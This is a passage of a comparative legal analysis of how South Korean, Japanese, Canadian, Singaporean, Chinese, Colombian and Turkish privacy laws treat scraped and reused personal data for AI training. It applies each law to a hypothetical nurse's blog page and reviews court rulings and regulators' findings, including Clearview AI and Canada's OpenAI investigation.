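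### Legitimate interests in the PIPC's guidelines

In a July 2024 guide, South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), accepted the legitimate-interests provision of PIPA, Article 15(1)(vi), as a basis for training AI on public personal data, according to *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the state-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute. The PIPC repeated this position in its generative AI guidelines of August 2025.

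The test has the same three parts as Brazil's: purpose, necessity and balancing. In South Korea, however, the developer's interest must clearly outweigh the data subject's rights. For the purpose part, the PIPC expects the developer to specify the system's intended uses, its users and its technical limits, and to anticipate foreseeable misuse, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

The word "clearly" makes the third part stricter than its Brazilian counterpart, because when the competing interests are evenly balanced, the test favours the controller in Brazil but the data subject in South Korea.

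Most of the PIPC's advice concerns safeguards, which reduce the harm to data subjects that is weighed in the balancing test. Before training, a developer should check where its data came from and leave out pages that carry a no-scraping notice. It should also delete, pseudonymise or anonymise resident registration numbers (the national ID), bank account numbers and card numbers. CommonPool, which contained passports and credit cards, would have needed much more cleaning than it got. The developer should then make the model resistant to attacks that extract training data, control access to the finished system, and filter its inputs and outputs. Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, adds that people need a feasible way to exercise their rights, and that the developer should tell them where technical limits hinder this.

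The PIPC also warned that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even when the data is public, Asia Business Daily reported. Developers therefore can't justify copying a page only because it is public, but they get little guidance from the warning on how much scraping is too much.

People may never learn that a company has scraped their data. *빅데이터 및 인공지능 시대, 정보주체 권리 보호 위한「개인정보보호법개정안」발의 기자회견* (2025), a press notice from the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (참여연대), criticizes PIPA's notice duties for applying mostly to processing based on consent. A developer that relies on legitimate interests therefore has few duties to notify people.

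### The nurse's page in South Korea

The register entry is the easiest item to justify, because training on it is unlikely to harm the nurse it describes. A developer with reasonable safeguards should pass all three parts of the test.

Training on the phone number is harder to justify, even though the nurse posted it herself. Under the 2016 ruling, she could be taken to have accepted calls from readers and perhaps a listing in a directory of health bloggers, but training a chatbot is further from her purpose in posting it. As in Brazil, training doesn't require the number, so the developer should remove it, even though phone numbers aren't among the identifiers the PIPC singled out.

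Article 23 of PIPA bars the processing of sensitive data, including health data, unless the person gives separate consent or another law requires or permits it. Legitimate interests are not enough, so a developer can't lawfully keep the colleague's illness in its corpus without her consent. The PIPC recommends that developers remove, pseudonymise or anonymise sensitive data before training, but PIPA has no exception for collecting sensitive data by accident and deleting it later.

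The patients' names fail the balancing test, as they do in Brazil. Checking sources, as the PIPC recommends, might catch the leaked file itself but would probably miss names that a blogger copied from it.

### How far the guidelines protect a developer

The August 2025 guidelines aren't legally binding, but Baker McKenzie expects the PIPC to judge companies by them. The firm also describes compliance as an affirmative defence, which slightly overstates the protection. The PIPC would find it awkward to punish a developer for relying on a legal basis it has publicly accepted, and Korean administrative law gives some protection to people who rely on an agency's stated position. But the PIPC accepted only that legitimate interests *can* support training. Each developer still has to do its own balancing test, and the PIPC can decide that the developer did it badly.

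The guidelines protect developers even less in court. Judges can interpret Article 15(1)(vi) differently from the regulator, and a developer sued for damages under PIPA must prove that it wasn't at fault. No Korean court appears to have ruled on whether legitimate interests cover training on scraped data. For now, the most important permission for AI developers in South Korea depends on a general clause and the regulator's interpretation of it.

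### Pseudonymised data

PIPA's second route, Article 28-2, lets a controller process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public-interest record-keeping, and it requires no balancing of interests. In *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, Min (2026) contrasts South Korea, where pseudonymisation is the condition that makes the further use lawful, with European practice, where it supports a separate legal basis.

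PIPA's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded research, so companies as well as universities can use this route. India's research exemption leaves unclear whether companies qualify. The PIPC revised its pseudonymisation guidelines on 31 March 2026, and MLex's *South Korea to allow more flexible use of pseudonymized data* describes the changes as making it easier to use such data to develop and update AI systems.

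This route suits a hospital, a bank or a phone company better than a scraper. Their records have a field for the name, which they can replace with a code. On the nurse's page, the identifying details are scattered through ordinary sentences, so replacing the names may not be enough. The scraper also needs another legal basis to collect the page. The PIPC's 2025 guidelines accordingly present pseudonymisation as one way for a company to reuse its own users' data when training falls outside the purpose for which it collected the data.

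Data subjects lose more control under this route. PIPA's rights of access, erasure and suspension do not apply to pseudonymised data, and in July 2025 the Supreme Court rejected an attempt by SK Telecom customers to stop the company from pseudonymising their data.

### Original data, with the regulator's approval

Pseudonymisation works badly for some kinds of training data. A voice with its distinctive features removed is of little use for detecting phone scams, and blurring pedestrians' faces may hide cues that a delivery robot needs. Until now, companies could use such recordings in their original form under a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary exemption with conditions. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026) describes an exemption granted in May 2026 for a system that films trauma patients on arrival at hospital. Many are unconscious, so the hospital asks for their consent afterwards and removes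 identifying details. 권 points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers in these trials never applied to join a sandbox.

On 20 August 2026, the National Assembly passed an amendment that makes such permission a regular part of PIPA. It lets a controller use lawfully collected personal data in its original form to develop or improve AI, beyond the purpose for which it collected the data and without fresh consent. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, in BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), sets out three requirements, all of which a controller must meet:

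1. Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI technology difficult to develop.
2. The controller has safeguards that meet standards set by decree, such as a secure processing environment.
3. The purpose includes promoting the public interest, promoting social benefit, or protecting the interests of data subjects or others, and the risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests is clearly low.

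The regulator's English announcement, PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), uses "or" to present the difficulty of using pseudonymised data and the public-interest purpose as alternative conditions. But it is an unofficial translation, and in Bae, Kim & Lee's account the bill requires both, which agrees with other descriptions of it.

The controller also needs the PIPC's approval for each case. The PIPC can add conditions and decides which of PIPA's ordinary rules to lift, including the restrictions on sensitive data and the duty to tell people where a company got their data. It must publish the applicant's name and a summary of any risk assessment. It must also halt the processing if the controller breaks the conditions or, without good reason, fails to start within six months. Reviews can be shorter for technology similar to what the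 PIPC has already approved.

The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027 (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*). The PIPC published a draft decree on 23 November 2026 that would require controllers to name a person in charge and destroy the data once they no longer need it. The public can comment until 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화*).

This amendment does little to help a company that crawls the web, because it covers only the reuse of data that a controller already holds lawfully. Bae, Kim & Lee note that new collection needs its own legal analysis. If a scraper copied details of the colleague's illness in breach of Article 23, the PIPC's approval couldn't make that collection lawful. The company that hosts the nurse's blog, however, could argue that it holds her posts lawfully and ask the PIPC to let it train on them, including those details.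 The amendment may therefore favour large platforms over developers that collect their data elsewhere.

The developer of a general chatbot would still struggle to qualify. In its study of the draft bills, KLRI concluded that most controllers would find it very hard to show that pseudonymised data would not be enough. It also thought that a profit motive shouldn't exclude a project with wider social benefits. That seems like the right reading of "social benefit", but it leaves the PIPC to decide which commercial products benefit society.

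### Korean objections and the PIPC's reply

Civic groups opposed the use of original data well before the vote. In January 2026, a coalition argued in 참여연대's *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개 및 민주적 통제 장치 마련 촉구 기자설명회* (2026) that the government's national AI plan assumed a few AI companies would get access to citizens' data in its original form, and that it offered people affected by AI neither rights nor remedies. Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, interviewed in 김 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, proposed giving people the right to know that their data has trained an AI system and the right to opt out. Lee (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* that the groups made a final attempt in August to stop the amendment.

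Korean campaigners had previously criticised a project at Incheon Airport that gave AI developers facial recognition data from travellers who had not consented, according to APC (2025), a network of digital rights organisations.

The PIPC replied that companies already had exemptions under industry-promotion laws, which protected privacy less well. It argued that the permission belongs in the general data protection law, where the privacy regulator reviews each use in advance and supervises it afterwards. This is a reasonable argument against leaving the sandboxes as they were, but it doesn't answer Jang's proposal, because the amendment gives individuals no opt-out and guarantees them notice only through a privacy policy or the PIPC's website.

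In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min (2026) objects that the amendment to PIPA gives the regulator a decision that controllers used to make within enforceable limits, and asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" The PIPC will approve projects, choose which protections to lift and then check its own approvals, while also promising to help AI products reach the market sooner. Publishing each decision lets outsiders criticise it, but doesn't give the people whose data is involved any say beforehand. KLRI also warns that the PIPC will need more specialist staff if applications increase.

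### Japan asks for a purpose

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) has no general list of legal bases. According to IAPP, the main questions for a company are usually whether it has stated its purpose, is going beyond that purpose, or is sharing data with others or sending it abroad. A company that collects personal data must specify its purpose, publish it or tell the person, and avoid deceptive or otherwise improper collection methods. A developer can meet the first two requirements by stating clearly on its website that it collects public web pages to train AI models.

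Japan's rules for ordinary data are therefore easier to meet than South Korea's, since developers don't have to weigh their interests against anyone else's. The APPI applies to companies abroad that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services, so a foreign chatbot provider has to state its purpose too (PwC Legal Japan, *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information*, 2026).

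Consent matters when a developer acquires sensitive data, passes personal data to a third party, or changes the stated purpose for using data. The third-party rule covers only data organised so that someone can look up particular people. It may not cover a raw collection of web pages, but it would cover a database of profiles built from those pages.

The APPI's sensitive category covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. A cabinet order adds details such as disabilities and treatment by a doctor. The category doesn't include sexual orientation or trade union membership, so a developer can collect those facts as ordinary data.

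Japan's APPI lets a company acquire sensitive data without consent if certain people or bodies have already made it public, including the data subject, government bodies, academic institutions, news organisations, professional writers, and religious and political organisations. The exception depends on who published the data, as India's exclusion does, but it also covers journalism. It waives only the consent requirement, so the APPI's other duties still apply.

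A developer with a published purpose can collect the phone number and the register entry from the nurse's page without consent. Collecting information about the colleague's illness requires the colleague's consent, because the nurse is not one of the listed publishers. Consent would not be needed if a newspaper had reported the illness. The patients' names also require consent if the page says where the list of patients came from, because the names then reveal that those people received treatment.

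A crawler can't make these distinctions reliably. Japan's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), pressed OpenAI on sensitive data as early as June 2023. Legal 500's *Japan* identifies the collection of public pages containing sensitive data as one of the legal uncertainties behind the 2026 reform.

### The exemption for "statistical processing"

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the reform on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later. It should take effect by July 2028. Until then, the existing consent rules apply.

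The new law waives consent for transferring personal data to third parties and for collecting publicly available sensitive data, if the data is used only for statistical analysis. AI development qualifies if the processing is comparable to statistical analysis, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), which described the bill before it passed. Companies that rely on the exemption must publish their name and details of the analysis, and both parties to a transfer must record in writing that they are using the exemption.

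The main uncertainty is which kinds of AI development are "comparable". Training a language model resembles producing statistics because the developer wants patterns across millions of pages and has no interest in any one person. The resemblance weakens if the model memorises the colleague's illness and repeats it to someone who asks about her. A system that builds a profile of each person would be harder still to describe as statistics. The PPC's regulations and guidelines will have to settle which systems qualify, and an ordinary chatbot could plausibly be included or excluded.

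The word "only" will also matter. If a developer scraped medical information to train a model and kept the same pages for a searchable archive, the exemption wouldn't protect the archive, because that use isn't for statistics.

If chatbot training does qualify, a developer could collect information about the colleague's illness from the nurse's page without consent, because the new exception, as Baker McKenzie describes it, requires the data to be public, regardless of who published it. The exception could also cover the patients' names, even though they were leaked. The PPC could narrow the exception in its regulations, and the ban on improper collection might stop a developer that knew about the leak. Otherwise, the reform would let developers collect information that Indian and Brazilian laws protect.

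The transfer exemption could have larger effects because it isn't limited to public data. A company could give its customer records to an AI developer without asking the customers, provided the developer used them only for qualifying work.

The reform is stricter in other areas. For children under 16, businesses must generally direct consent requests and notices to a parent or guardian, unless they have good reason not to know the child's age. Baker McKenzie also describes new transparency rules for facial and other biometric data and broader powers for the PPC to order companies to stop.

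### The dispute in the Diet

Among the opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted with the ruling coalition, while the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against, arguing that the reform could still disadvantage the public. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reported that some opposition parties had asked the government to exclude sensitive data from the exemption, but the government kept medical history, race and criminal records in it.

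Critics also wanted stronger penalties. The new administrative fine equals what a company gained from its violation, and it applies only to serious cases that affect more than 1,000 people. A web corpus would easily include data on that many people. It would be harder to work out how much a developer gained from unlawfully using one part of a huge dataset, and the PPC has yet to set out how it will calculate this. A company that exercised reasonable care pays no fine. Jiji Press attributes these limits to business concerns that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data.

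Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, defended the lack of a general opt-out by saying that one would hinder the adoption of AI, according to apd.cat's *Japan will allow using personal data without consent for AI*. A better argument is that opt-outs can skew medical statistics, as the consent requirement did in the Canadian stroke registry. But that doesn't explain why a company should be free to train a commercial chatbot on someone's medical history after she has asked it not to.

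## How do Canada, Singapore, China and other consent-first laws draw the line around public data?

In Singapore, data counts as public if the public can get at it. In Canada, China and Türkiye, it also matters whether the person supplied the data herself or, in China, whether someone else disclosed it lawfully. In Colombia, the line depends mainly on the kind of fact. Without consent, a developer could probably train on most of the nurse's page in Singapore but may not be able to use any of it in Canada. All five laws waive only the consent requirement, so none goes as far as India's exclusion.

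### Canada's list of five sources

The list of five public sources under PIPEDA, Canada's federal law, took effect on 1 January 2001, three years before Facebook opened. Under the Government of Canada's text, any use of information from professional directories, statutory registries or court records must relate directly to the source's purpose. A phone directory counts as a public source only if subscribers can refuse to appear in it.

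Most of the list is useless to a developer, because training a chatbot is unrelated to the reasons a court publishes a judgment or a trade body lists its members. Publications are the exception, because that class requires only that the person supplied the information. It would cover what a novelist told a magazine about her childhood, but not what the magazine learned from her neighbours.

How much of the web a developer can use therefore depends on whether a web page is a "publication". The regulation includes electronic publications, and its list of examples doesn't seem to be complete. But in February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec refused to count social media as publications. They reasoned that if every public page were a publication, the exception would leave little of the consent rule, and people would lose the control they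 have by editing, hiding or deleting their posts. This makes sense for a Facebook profile, which its owner often changes, but is less convincing for a blog, whose author writes for strangers much as a columnist does.

### The Clearview rulings

The commissioners were investigating Clearview AI, an American company whose crawler copies faces from public sites such as YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. Its software computes a numerical identifier for each face. A police officer who uploads a photograph gets back matching pictures and links to their source pages. *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), a judgment of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, mentions 30 billion images by 2023. Clearview gathers pictures in much the same way as the makers of image training sets do, although it doesn't make chatbots.

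Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation, but refused to stop collecting images of Canadians' faces or to delete those it had. In December 2021 the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia ordered it to do both, and it challenged the orders in court.

British Columbia's list of public sources also covers publications available to the public, but without the federal condition that the person provided the information. Clearview therefore needed to show only that social media pages were publications. On 18 February 2026 the appeal court upheld the commissioner's view that they weren't. But it decided only that his reading was reasonable, not that it was the best one, so a later commissioner could defend a somewhat wider reading on the same basis.

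In Alberta, Clearview also invoked section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects expression. On 8 May 2025, Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench accepted that the commissioner's narrow reading of the list was reasonable, but held that the list, read that way, was unconstitutional.

According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the judge first found that the law limited Clearview's expression because it kept the company from developing its tool. He then considered whether Alberta could justify the limit. Clearview conceded that the law served an important aim, giving people some control over their information, and that requiring consent was a rational means to it. But the judge found the limit unjustified because the law was too broad. It would also require consent from search engines, which copy the same pages and provide a service nearly everyone uses.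 According to Canadian Lawyer, the judge struck out the words that gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples, so that "publication" could take its ordinary, wider meaning.

As a result, posts that people put online without using privacy settings counted as publicly available in Alberta, according to the law firm Blakes. Alberta's regulation also requires that it be reasonable to assume the person provided the information. This is easier for scrapers to meet than the federal wording, because a developer's assumption can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

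The argument applies fairly well to language models. Dentons reads the ruling as protecting scraping when it is part of a process that conveys meaning, and a chatbot's answers convey meaning at least as plainly as a list of matching photographs. The comparison with search engines helps developers less, because a search engine sends users to the page, where the author can still change or remove what she wrote, while a model can repeat a memorised sentence after the page is gone. A legislature could also protect search engines by exempting them by name and keep the consent rule for everyone else.

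The ruling dealt only with Alberta's law. A commentary on Mondaq calls it strong support for the view that the federal list is also unconstitutional, though the ruling doesn't bind the federal commissioner. The same objection seems to apply, because the federal list is at least as narrow. But Clearview didn't argue freedom of expression in British Columbia, so the point wasn't tested there, and Bill C-36 may replace the federal list before a court considers the question.

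Clearview won its constitutional argument in Alberta but lost the case because of its purpose in collecting the data. Alberta's law, like British Columbia's, allows an organisation to collect personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, whether or not consent is needed. The judge held that mass surveillance through facial recognition was not such a purpose, and British Columbia's appeal court upheld the same conclusion there. These findings are of little help in assessing chatbots, which developers don't build to identify strangers for the police. The Canadian commissioners' investigations of OpenAI and X are a better guide to how they judge the purpose of building a chatbot.

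**Companies that have left.** Clearview argued that British Columbia's law no longer applied to it because it had stopped doing business in the province. The court disagreed because a regulator can make orders about what a company did before it left, and because Clearview was still collecting the faces of people in the province, which was a sufficient connection by itself. The court noted that the technology was "completely indifferent to location". The commissioner had also asked why Clearview couldn't stop collecting residents' faces and block searches for them, as it had agreed to do in an Illinois lawsuit. Clearview replied that it couldn't do this for British Columbia but didn't explain why.

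This part of the judgment matters most to AI developers, because web crawlers also collect data regardless of where people live. A developer that has never sold anything in the province could try to distinguish its case from Clearview's, but the court treated the continuing collection as itself a connection to the province.

Alberta's appeal court came to a similar conclusion on 4 December 2026. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court found a connection to Alberta in Clearview's past sales and in a business model that made collecting Albertans' images unavoidable. The court also upheld the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose. That finding is enough to sustain the order whatever "publication" means, so Clearview's defeat doesn't by itself show whether the wider meaning from 2025 still stands. A developer who wants to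 rely on that meaning would need to check the appeal judgment for this.

The Supreme Court of Canada may also take up the subject. Clearview applied in April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. According to the Court's docket in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), the written arguments were complete by early June, but there was no decision at that point.

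### The nurse's page in Canada

Of the four items, only the phone number has a real chance of counting as publicly available under the federal list. The nurse provided it, so it qualifies if her blog is a publication, which it probably isn't under the commissioners' interpretation. PIPEDA allows implied consent in some situations, but by posting her number she agreed at most to receive calls.

The colleague's illness and the patients' names don't qualify as public data, however broadly a court reads "publication", because the people concerned didn't provide the information. British Columbia's law would treat the illness differently if a newspaper had reported it, since its list covers newspaper reports regardless of where the facts came from.

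The register entry does not qualify because training has too little to do with the register's purpose. The regulator could also refuse because the crawler found the entry on a blog, not in the register.

### Singapore asks whether the public can reach it

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) also starts from consent, but its exception for public data is much wider. The definition, as LawPlayer reproduces it, covers personal data that is "generally available to the public", including what people can observe by reasonably expected means at a place or event open to the public, such as a face in a parade crowd. The definition sets no conditions on who made the data available or why.

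A crawler can apply this test. Reaching a page without logging in or paying establishes most of what the developer needs to show, whereas under India's Act the developer must also know who wrote the page. India's Act also leaves open whether deleted posts remain usable. In Singapore, general guidelines from the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), treat data that was public when it was collected as still usable after it disappears from public view.

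On 20 July 2026, after a month of public consultation, the PDPC issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI, confirming that developers may rely on the exception to scrape training data. The guidelines are advisory, but Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that they interpret binding duties.

Most of the difficulty concerns pages that are only partly open. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* explains that developers must carefully assess whether content behind a paywall, registration page or other access restriction is still publicly available. In the June draft, which DSCI summarised, the PDPC defined a digital barrier as a technical or financial measure that meaningfully restricts access, and added that data behind one could still be public. That is sensible, since a free registration form keeps almost nobody out, but developers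 still have to judge how much each site's barrier restricts access.

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI*, a developer must also keep a written record of its assessment and produce it if the PDPC asks. This is far less work than tracing authors, because one assessment can cover every page on a site.

The same summary advises people who don't want their data scraped to put up digital barriers. The nurse can do this, but her colleague and the patients can't, because it isn't their blog. Singapore's approach gives the person who runs a website control over the data of everyone it mentions. Asking who published the data is clumsy, but it at least takes into account that the publisher and the person the data describes can be different people.

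### Reasonableness, and two exceptions for companies with their own data

Even where a developer needs no consent to use public data, section 18 of Singapore's PDPA lets it collect, use or disclose personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The Canadian test that Clearview failed has almost the same wording, so a company that built a face-search engine from Singaporeans' public photographs could also breach section 18.

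An ordinary chatbot should pass the reasonableness test, since the PDPC probably wouldn't have published guidance on scraping for generative AI if it thought that purpose was inherently unreasonable. Particular choices are more likely to fail, such as keeping a file after learning that it came from a leak, or building a model to guess which people are ill. Stephenson Harwood calls the position on unrestricted pages "straightforward", which is fair with respect to consent but leaves out the second requirement, that the purpose be reasonable.

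The PDPA's schedules also contain exceptions for business improvement and research (*Personal Data Protection*, Singapore Statutes Online), which mostly help companies that already hold data about their customers.

Under the business-improvement exception, a company may use personal data without consent to improve its products or develop new ones. The company must not reasonably be able to achieve that purpose with data that doesn't identify anyone, and a reasonable person must consider the use appropriate. A shop that trains a recommendation system on purchase histories can often meet the first condition, because the system has to link each customer's purchases. A language model developer would find it harder, because the model can learn to write from conversations with the names removed.

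The research exception has a similar condition about identifiable data. The research must also have a clear public benefit, nobody may use the results to make a decision affecting the person, and publications must not identify them. A hospital's study of rare diseases fits the exception more easily than a company's work on its next product. As in India, a commercial developer could argue that its training run is research, but it would also have to show the public benefit.

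A company that fits neither exception needs its users' consent to train on their data, and the July guidelines made that consent harder to get. Baker McKenzie reports that a notice about "new product development" is no longer enough for large-scale training or fine-tuning of generative models, and that the notice must mention this use expressly. A chatbot company may therefore need specific consent to train on what its customers type, while others can crawl what the same people post in public without telling them. This difference is a little odd but defensible, because people expect more privacy in a conversation than on a public page, though it does not help people whom others write about.

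### The nurse's page in Singapore

All four items are generally available to the public, so the developer needs no consent for any of them. The phone number is a simple case, although a careful developer would still filter it out.

Most of the register entry may not need the exception, because the PDPA's main rules don't apply to business contact information, such as a person's name and job title, unless she gave it solely for personal purposes.

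The example of the colleague's illness shows how much Singapore's law leaves to the reasonable-person test in section 18. The law has no separate statutory category of sensitive data, and it defines personal data to include data "whether true or not", so it would treat a false rumour about her health the same as a true one. A reasonable person might well accept that a crawler collected the remark among billions of others, but object if the developer did nothing to stop the model from repeating it.

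The names on a leaked patient list are also available to anyone who opens the page, and the definition makes no exception for leaks. Knowingly training on such a list is hard to call appropriate. But a crawler wouldn't detect the leak, and a developer who never checked is in a better position than one who did. A court could respond by asking what a reasonable developer would have looked for.

### China: lawful disclosure within a reasonable scope

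China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, has no general legitimate-interests ground. A developer who can't get consent must rely on another ground in Article 13. For web data, the relevant one is the sixth, which covers using personal information within a reasonable scope if the person it describes or someone else has lawfully disclosed it.

This resembles India's exclusion, but the data stays under the law, and publication by someone else only has to be lawful, not legally required. An ordinary newspaper report can therefore qualify.

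Article 27 adds two limits:

- The person can refuse. Once she has clearly done so, the developer can no longer rely on the fact that the information is public.
- If the processing has a major influence on her rights and interests, the developer needs her consent even though the information is public.

"Reasonable scope" has no fixed meaning. An earlier draft of the law tied the use of public information to its purpose at the time of disclosure and required new consent for any use beyond that, but the legislature dropped this from the final text. A developer can therefore argue that training need not match the purpose of the original post. That would be difficult to argue in Türkiye or under three of Canada's five classes. The change doesn't make every use reasonable, and a system that scores job applicants from their old posts would probably have a major influence on them.

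Before the PIPL, two Chinese courts disagreed about whether a person could stop a company from republishing a court judgment that named them. In both cases, the company had taken the judgment from the official website, and the person had asked the company to remove it. A court in Suzhou found for the person, reasoning that she could object to further circulation of her information even though a court had published it first. A court in Beijing found for the company, giving more weight to the public's interest in open judgments. The PIPL's express right to refuse seems to favour the Suzhou approach, at least where the information matters more to the person than to the public.

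The right to refuse is hard to use against model training, because a person has to know that a developer holds her data before she can object, and Article 27 doesn't require developers to keep a register of refusals. The right works best against a company that displays the information, as in the two court cases, because the person can see what she is objecting to.

China's PIPL has stricter rules for sensitive information, which includes health, biometrics, religious belief, financial accounts, movements, and everything about children under 14. Article 29 requires separate consent to process it. It is debatable whether this applies to sensitive facts that people have made public themselves, such as a man's blog posts about his diabetes, because Article 13 waives consent for disclosed information and doesn't exclude sensitive facts. Developers are safer assuming that Article 29 applies, because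 the law specially protects sensitive information for the harm it can do, and publication doesn't reduce that harm.

### Training-data duties in China

China is unusual in also having rules written for generative AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and improve the data's accuracy and diversity. If the data includes personal information, the provider must have consent or meet another condition set by law.

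The last clause doesn't change the legal grounds for training. Article 13 of the PIPL still applies, so developers can use public information within a reasonable scope. But the clause lets the internet regulator raise a privacy failure in the training data when it supervises the service, in addition to any case under the PIPL. The Measures don't cover companies that develop models without offering them to the public.

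China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. A developer that collects its own data should keep records of the collection. It should not collect web pages that a site's robots.txt file tells crawlers to leave alone, or personal information whose owner has refused collection. Ordinary personal information needs consent and sensitive information needs separate consent, unless another legal condition is met.

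The robots.txt rule gives website owners a free way to refuse crawling. It is doubtful that such a file counts as a digital barrier under the definition in Singapore's draft, because it contains only a request to stay away and does not block crawlers. Like a digital barrier, though, it is controlled by the site's operator rather than the people described on the site.

The standard is a recommendation, but a company that wants approval for a public chatbot has good reason to follow it. Much of it concerns content that China forbids. Under the standard, developers should sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It sets no comparable threshold for personal information.

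### The nurse's page in China

The nurse disclosed the phone number herself, so a developer may use it within a reasonable scope until she refuses. As in Brazil and South Korea, the necessity requirement is still a reason to remove it.

The register entry is usable too, because the registrar disclosed it lawfully. It makes little difference that the crawler found a copy, as long as the information was already lawfully public.

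Whether the developer can use the information about the colleague's illness without consent depends on whether the nurse disclosed it lawfully. She probably didn't, because she had no permission and China's Civil Code protects private health information against disclosure by individuals as well as companies. If the disclosure was unlawful, Article 13's exception doesn't apply, and the developer needs the colleague's separate consent. The exception even more clearly doesn't cover the patients' names, because they were first disclosed in a leak.

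For these four items, China's law lets a developer collect roughly the same data as India's. However, it gives the nurse a right to refuse that India's Act doesn't.

### Colombia and Türkiye

Colombia's data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, waives authorisation for data "of a public nature". The decree that implements it defines such data by its content. It lists a person's profession, civil status and position as a public servant as examples, and public registers, official gazettes and final court judgments as places where such data may appear. Colombia's regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, confirmed in a 2024 circular on AI that information isn't public merely because it is accessible on the internet. On the nurse's page, the register entry would therefore qualify, and the other three items would need consent or another exception. A developer can't tell which items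 are public from the page's address or its privacy settings, but software can sort job titles from diagnoses far more reliably than it can identify authors. The consent rule still covers a great deal of harmless self-published writing.

Türkiye's Law No. 6698 waives explicit consent for data that a person has made public, and the regulator interprets this exception according to what she intended. The regulator gives the example of a person who puts a phone number in an advertisement for a used car. A buyer may call about the car, but a company may not use the number for marketing. Since June 2024, the law has also let others process sensitive data that a person has made public, if the use fits her intention in doing so. This protects a blogger better than India's or China's test, because the exception depends on how others use her words as well as on who published them. Large-scale training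 is hard to fit within the exception, since few people have published anything with training in mind. Türkiye also has a legitimate-interests ground for ordinary data, as Brazil and South Korea do. A developer there would probably rely on that ground for the nurse's phone number, and would then have to explain why the number was needed for training.

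## What have regulators done about model training so far?

Regulators have mostly responded to model training with warnings, recommendations and negotiated changes. Canada's investigation of OpenAI, which ended in May 2026, is the only major investigation in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Japan or India to have produced a full ruling on training with scraped web pages. The four regulators who ran it agreed that OpenAI had broken the law, but disagreed about whether its later changes had solved the problem. The largest fines in these countries concerned children's accounts and leaks. In India, nobody can yet enforce the new Act against a developer.

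### Canada's findings on OpenAI

The privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, came from scraping, and the rest was licensed.

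The commissioners accepted that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose, a test that Clearview had failed, but they objected to how much data OpenAI had collected. Its sources included social media and discussion forums, which contain facts about people's health and politics, information about children, and rumours. At the time, OpenAI removed only duplicates, a few kinds of website (such as pornographic ones) and content that broke its policies. The commissioners concluded that the benefits of training this way did not outweigh the risk to privacy.

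The commissioners reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's use of its customers' conversations, which they found proportionate. OpenAI had detached the conversations from user accounts and run them through a tool that removed some identifying details. This filtering was much of the reason for the different conclusion, even though people may confide more in a chatbot than they post on a forum.

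OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented to the use of their public posts and chats. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners rejected both claims. Canadian law generally requires express consent for sensitive information and for uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect, and few people expected model training when OpenAI built these models. OpenAI had not claimed the exception for publicly available information, and the commissioners noted that its sources were too varied for the exception to apply.

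Quebec's regulator, applying a more specific law, found that OpenAI gave users of the free web version of ChatGPT too little information about training and should have excluded everyone's chats from training by default. The investigation also found failings in accuracy, access and retention. For example, OpenAI had no retention schedule for scraped data and kept it for as long as it was needed to train later models.

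The four regulators then disagreed about where this left OpenAI:

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Complaint well founded, conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Complaint well founded, unresolved |
| Alberta | Complaint well founded, unresolved |
| Quebec | Purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; consent and retention unresolved |

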